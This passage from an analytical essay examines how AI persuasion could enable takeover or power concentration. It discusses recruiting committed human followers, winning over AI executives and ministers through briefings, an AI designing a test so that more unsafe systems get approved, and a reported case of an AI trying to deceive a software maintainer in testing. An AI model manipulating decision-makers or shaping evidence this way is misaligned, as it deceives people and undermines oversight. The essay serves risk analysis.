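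The obstacles Simon describes, scarce attention and entrenched views, count most against scenarios that require persuading a majority. Only one or two voters in a hundred answer a campaign's chatbot, and about one person in a hundred gets their news mainly from chatbots. But a state that runs the television channels already has an audience. One reader of the 2021 essay thought a dangerous outcome wouldn't require companions, and imagined AI making censorship a hundred times cheaper and propaganda twice as effective. People may also obey a dictatorship they dislike because they expect everyone else to obey it.

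A committed minority is easier to assemble. If a chatbot has 500 million users and one in 100,000 is willing to act on its behalf, it has 5,000 recruits. An experiment that measured the average change in opinion would not detect them.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post, cites people who have damaged their own lives for a chatbot as evidence that recruits exist. Willing recruits may not be useful, though. The Reddit users who posted for their chatbots had little success with outsiders. A commenter on the post suspected that the most useful recruits would be young engineers and security experts, but found that they seemed unusually resistant to attachment to an AI. The same commenter thought that five people with different skills could still achieve a lot if they all trusted the same AI, because strangers normally find it hard to coordinate. The AI would then be the trusted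 intermediary between its followers.

### A handful of people

The EU's definition of harmful manipulation, as quoted in EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), includes AI that targets "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats an AI's influence over a human as a weak link in many other risks, including loss of control. One example is the software maintainer whom an AI tried to deceive in AISI's testing.

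*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the heads of AI companies are the most obvious first targets. They tend to expect AI to turn out well, and like anyone else, they are biased towards what they helped create. Their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to nearly a billion people. An AI that won over one of these executives could gain a mass audience without having to attract it. Persuaders usually target opinion leaders for their followers, but these executives would also be worth persuading for the decisions they make.

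The shortage of attention offers little protection here. An executive who has an AI assistant summarise the morning's reports already gives the assistant their attention. An outsider who wants to influence a government minister usually has to go through an aide, a trusted intermediary whose audience is the minister alone. If an AI writes the minister's briefing, it takes over part of the aide's job. The necessity argument, that AI can manipulate a population only through trusted humans, therefore has little bearing on this case, even if it is right about the public.

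Leaders may be harder to persuade than the public, because they know their subject well and many people try to influence them. But the large persuasion experiments did not test ministers or chief executives, so it is unclear how much harder.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. Binder compares this to market making, in which a trader profits by buying from people who want to sell now and selling later to people who want to buy. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it is talking to, who could check every claim and still agree.

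However, such a deal has to benefit only the people who make it. An AI might truthfully show a company's directors that a risky product launch would make them rich, while everybody else bore most of the risk. Honest persuasion could therefore still end in disaster.

### When leaders need fewer followers

Resistance to persuasion also protects people because leaders need many others to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce. These people can refuse orders or go on strike. If AI systems loyal to one person did their jobs, that person would no longer have to persuade the people they replaced.

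The number of people that coup plotters need to persuade would then fall towards zero. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few officials or AI company leaders could keep superhuman abilities, including persuasion, for themselves and use them to build up power until they could stage a coup. Persuasion would matter most during this build-up, while the plotters still needed human allies.

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend. The number comes from gut estimates combined with a simple model, and it is not an estimate of manipulation. But if so few people could end up in control, someone who wanted to influence the outcome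 might need to persuade only a few of them.

Most of the risk in this estimate involves a head of government, which suggests that winning over one company head would not be enough. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

### Where current AI stands

Whether any of this is close depends on how persuasive AI is outside short test conversations. In the October 2026 assessment for Forethought, Linch compared AI's persuasiveness with four levels of ability: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the best humans, and something meaningfully better than the best humans. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional, even though it beat debaters and canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and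 colleagues.

The definition of persuasion explains part of the difference. Linch counts any skilled attempt to change someone's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. Winning a debate about housing policy is a small part of this definition, which also includes lying, forming relationships, inventing a religion, and making a subject so unpleasant that people avoid thinking about it. It excludes crude threats and bribes.

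Linch also thinks the laboratory tests are contrived and gives more weight to the apparent lack of AI persuasion in the real world. In December, Linch added that people in persuasion-heavy jobs seem to use language models about as much as other office workers do. If AI did many of their tasks at a professional level, they would probably have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have.

Experiments may understate AI's ability to manipulate people, because researchers cannot ethically let a model lie as freely as a real manipulator would. Linch expects that most researchers who study AI persuasion would give more weight to the laboratory results and rate current AI's ability higher.

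The assessment is a better guide to mass persuasion than to advising a minister. Because the definition includes getting attention, an AI that nobody listens to scores badly however good its arguments are. An AI that writes the minister's briefings already has the minister's attention. The evidence from adoption is also fairly weak, since a salesperson might avoid AI because customers dislike talking to it.

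### What the lack of visible effects implies

Tadepalli found little sign of AI persuasion in elections or on social media. In some influence operations, the operators used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These findings are good evidence against some dangers but not others.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI can already sway whole populations. If it can, the chance of seeing as little as Tadepalli saw would be perhaps 10 percent, compared with 95 percent if it can't. Seeing so little should therefore lower their estimate from 20 percent to under 3 percent.

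Suppose they also think there is a 20 percent chance that, within a few years, an AI could talk a few officials into a disastrous decision. Even if this is true, they might have had an 80 percent chance of seeing little in 2026. Seeing little should then lower their estimate only to about 17 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that evidence counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory predicted something different.

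Tadepalli's evidence bears indirectly on small audiences. He treats persuasion as a rare chance to compare AI's test results with its real-world performance on a task that is hard to grade. If AI does much worse outside the tests, it may also be worse at office politics than its debating record suggests. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gave another reason to expect slow progress: evolution has shaped people for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so AI should surpass them at mathematics first. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research, but still considers such persuasion a key ability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover.

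Models could become more persuasive without becoming larger, since training and instructions affect persuasiveness more than size does. The training and instructions that make models more persuasive also tend to make them less accurate, and UK AISI suggests that a model trying to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, a model that knew more could be just as persuasive with fewer errors, leaving people fewer warning signs.

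Long working relationships could matter more than either. The FAR.AI talk distinguishes the ability to get users to see an AI as a social partner from the ability to persuade or deceive them. The 2021 essay gives 15 percent odds to an AI that half of people would trust over their other sources for the next few days, even after a warning that it might lie. Current evidence shows nothing close to that level of trust. Four weeks with a new chatbot raised trust only slightly, but an official might work with the same assistant for years.

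When a decision is hard to reverse, it also matters less that an AI's effect on opinion fades. If an official signs such an order and regrets it six months later, the order is still hard to undo.

### Checks, rivals and colleagues

Important decision-makers can have staff verify what an AI tells them, which protects them from invented facts but less from an AI that chooses which true facts to collect. Linch counts such selection as a form of persuasion, and game theorists have worked out how powerful it can be.

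Suppose an official must approve or reject 100 new systems, 30 of which are safe. The official approves a system only if it is at least 50 percent likely to be safe. With a perfect test, the official would approve the 30 safe systems. Now suppose an AI designs the test to get as many approvals as possible, so that it passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the systems that pass are safe, so the official approves all 60. The AI has doubled approvals without lying, even if the official knows exactly how the test works.

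The official could avoid this by asking someone else to design a second test. Competing persuaders can help in the same way, because each has a reason to point out what the others leave out. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* thought if everyone had persuasive AI, more people would compete for influence and power would spread out. That depends on everyone having equally good tools. Kokotajlo expected large movements to have better ones, because they have more money and data. In Davidson and colleagues' scenario, the officials would have tools that nobody else had.

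*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's broader objection that people adapt. They notice strange events and push back, whereas a computer can be secure one minute and hacked the next. The author replies that Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway, and that an AI could support many ambitious people at once and concentrate on those who made progress. Those two cases show that people can seize power, but not that anyone can do so reliably, and the author acknowledges that most who try fail.

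Colleagues may be the best protection, depending on how many of them an AI must persuade. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one person. If it can approach 20 people and needs only one to agree, its chance of success is 88 percent. If a decision needs five people to agree, its chance is 1 in 100,000. If each of the 20 also has a 10 percent chance of reporting a strange request, the chance that at least one will is 88 percent.

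These figures assume that people make up their minds independently. If all five get their information from the same assistant, it could mislead them together, and its chance of success could be close to 10 percent again. Independent conversation also matters in Linch's example of the generals, who each wrongly believe that the others support a coup. They could discover the mistake by talking to one another, unless each was too afraid to ask first.
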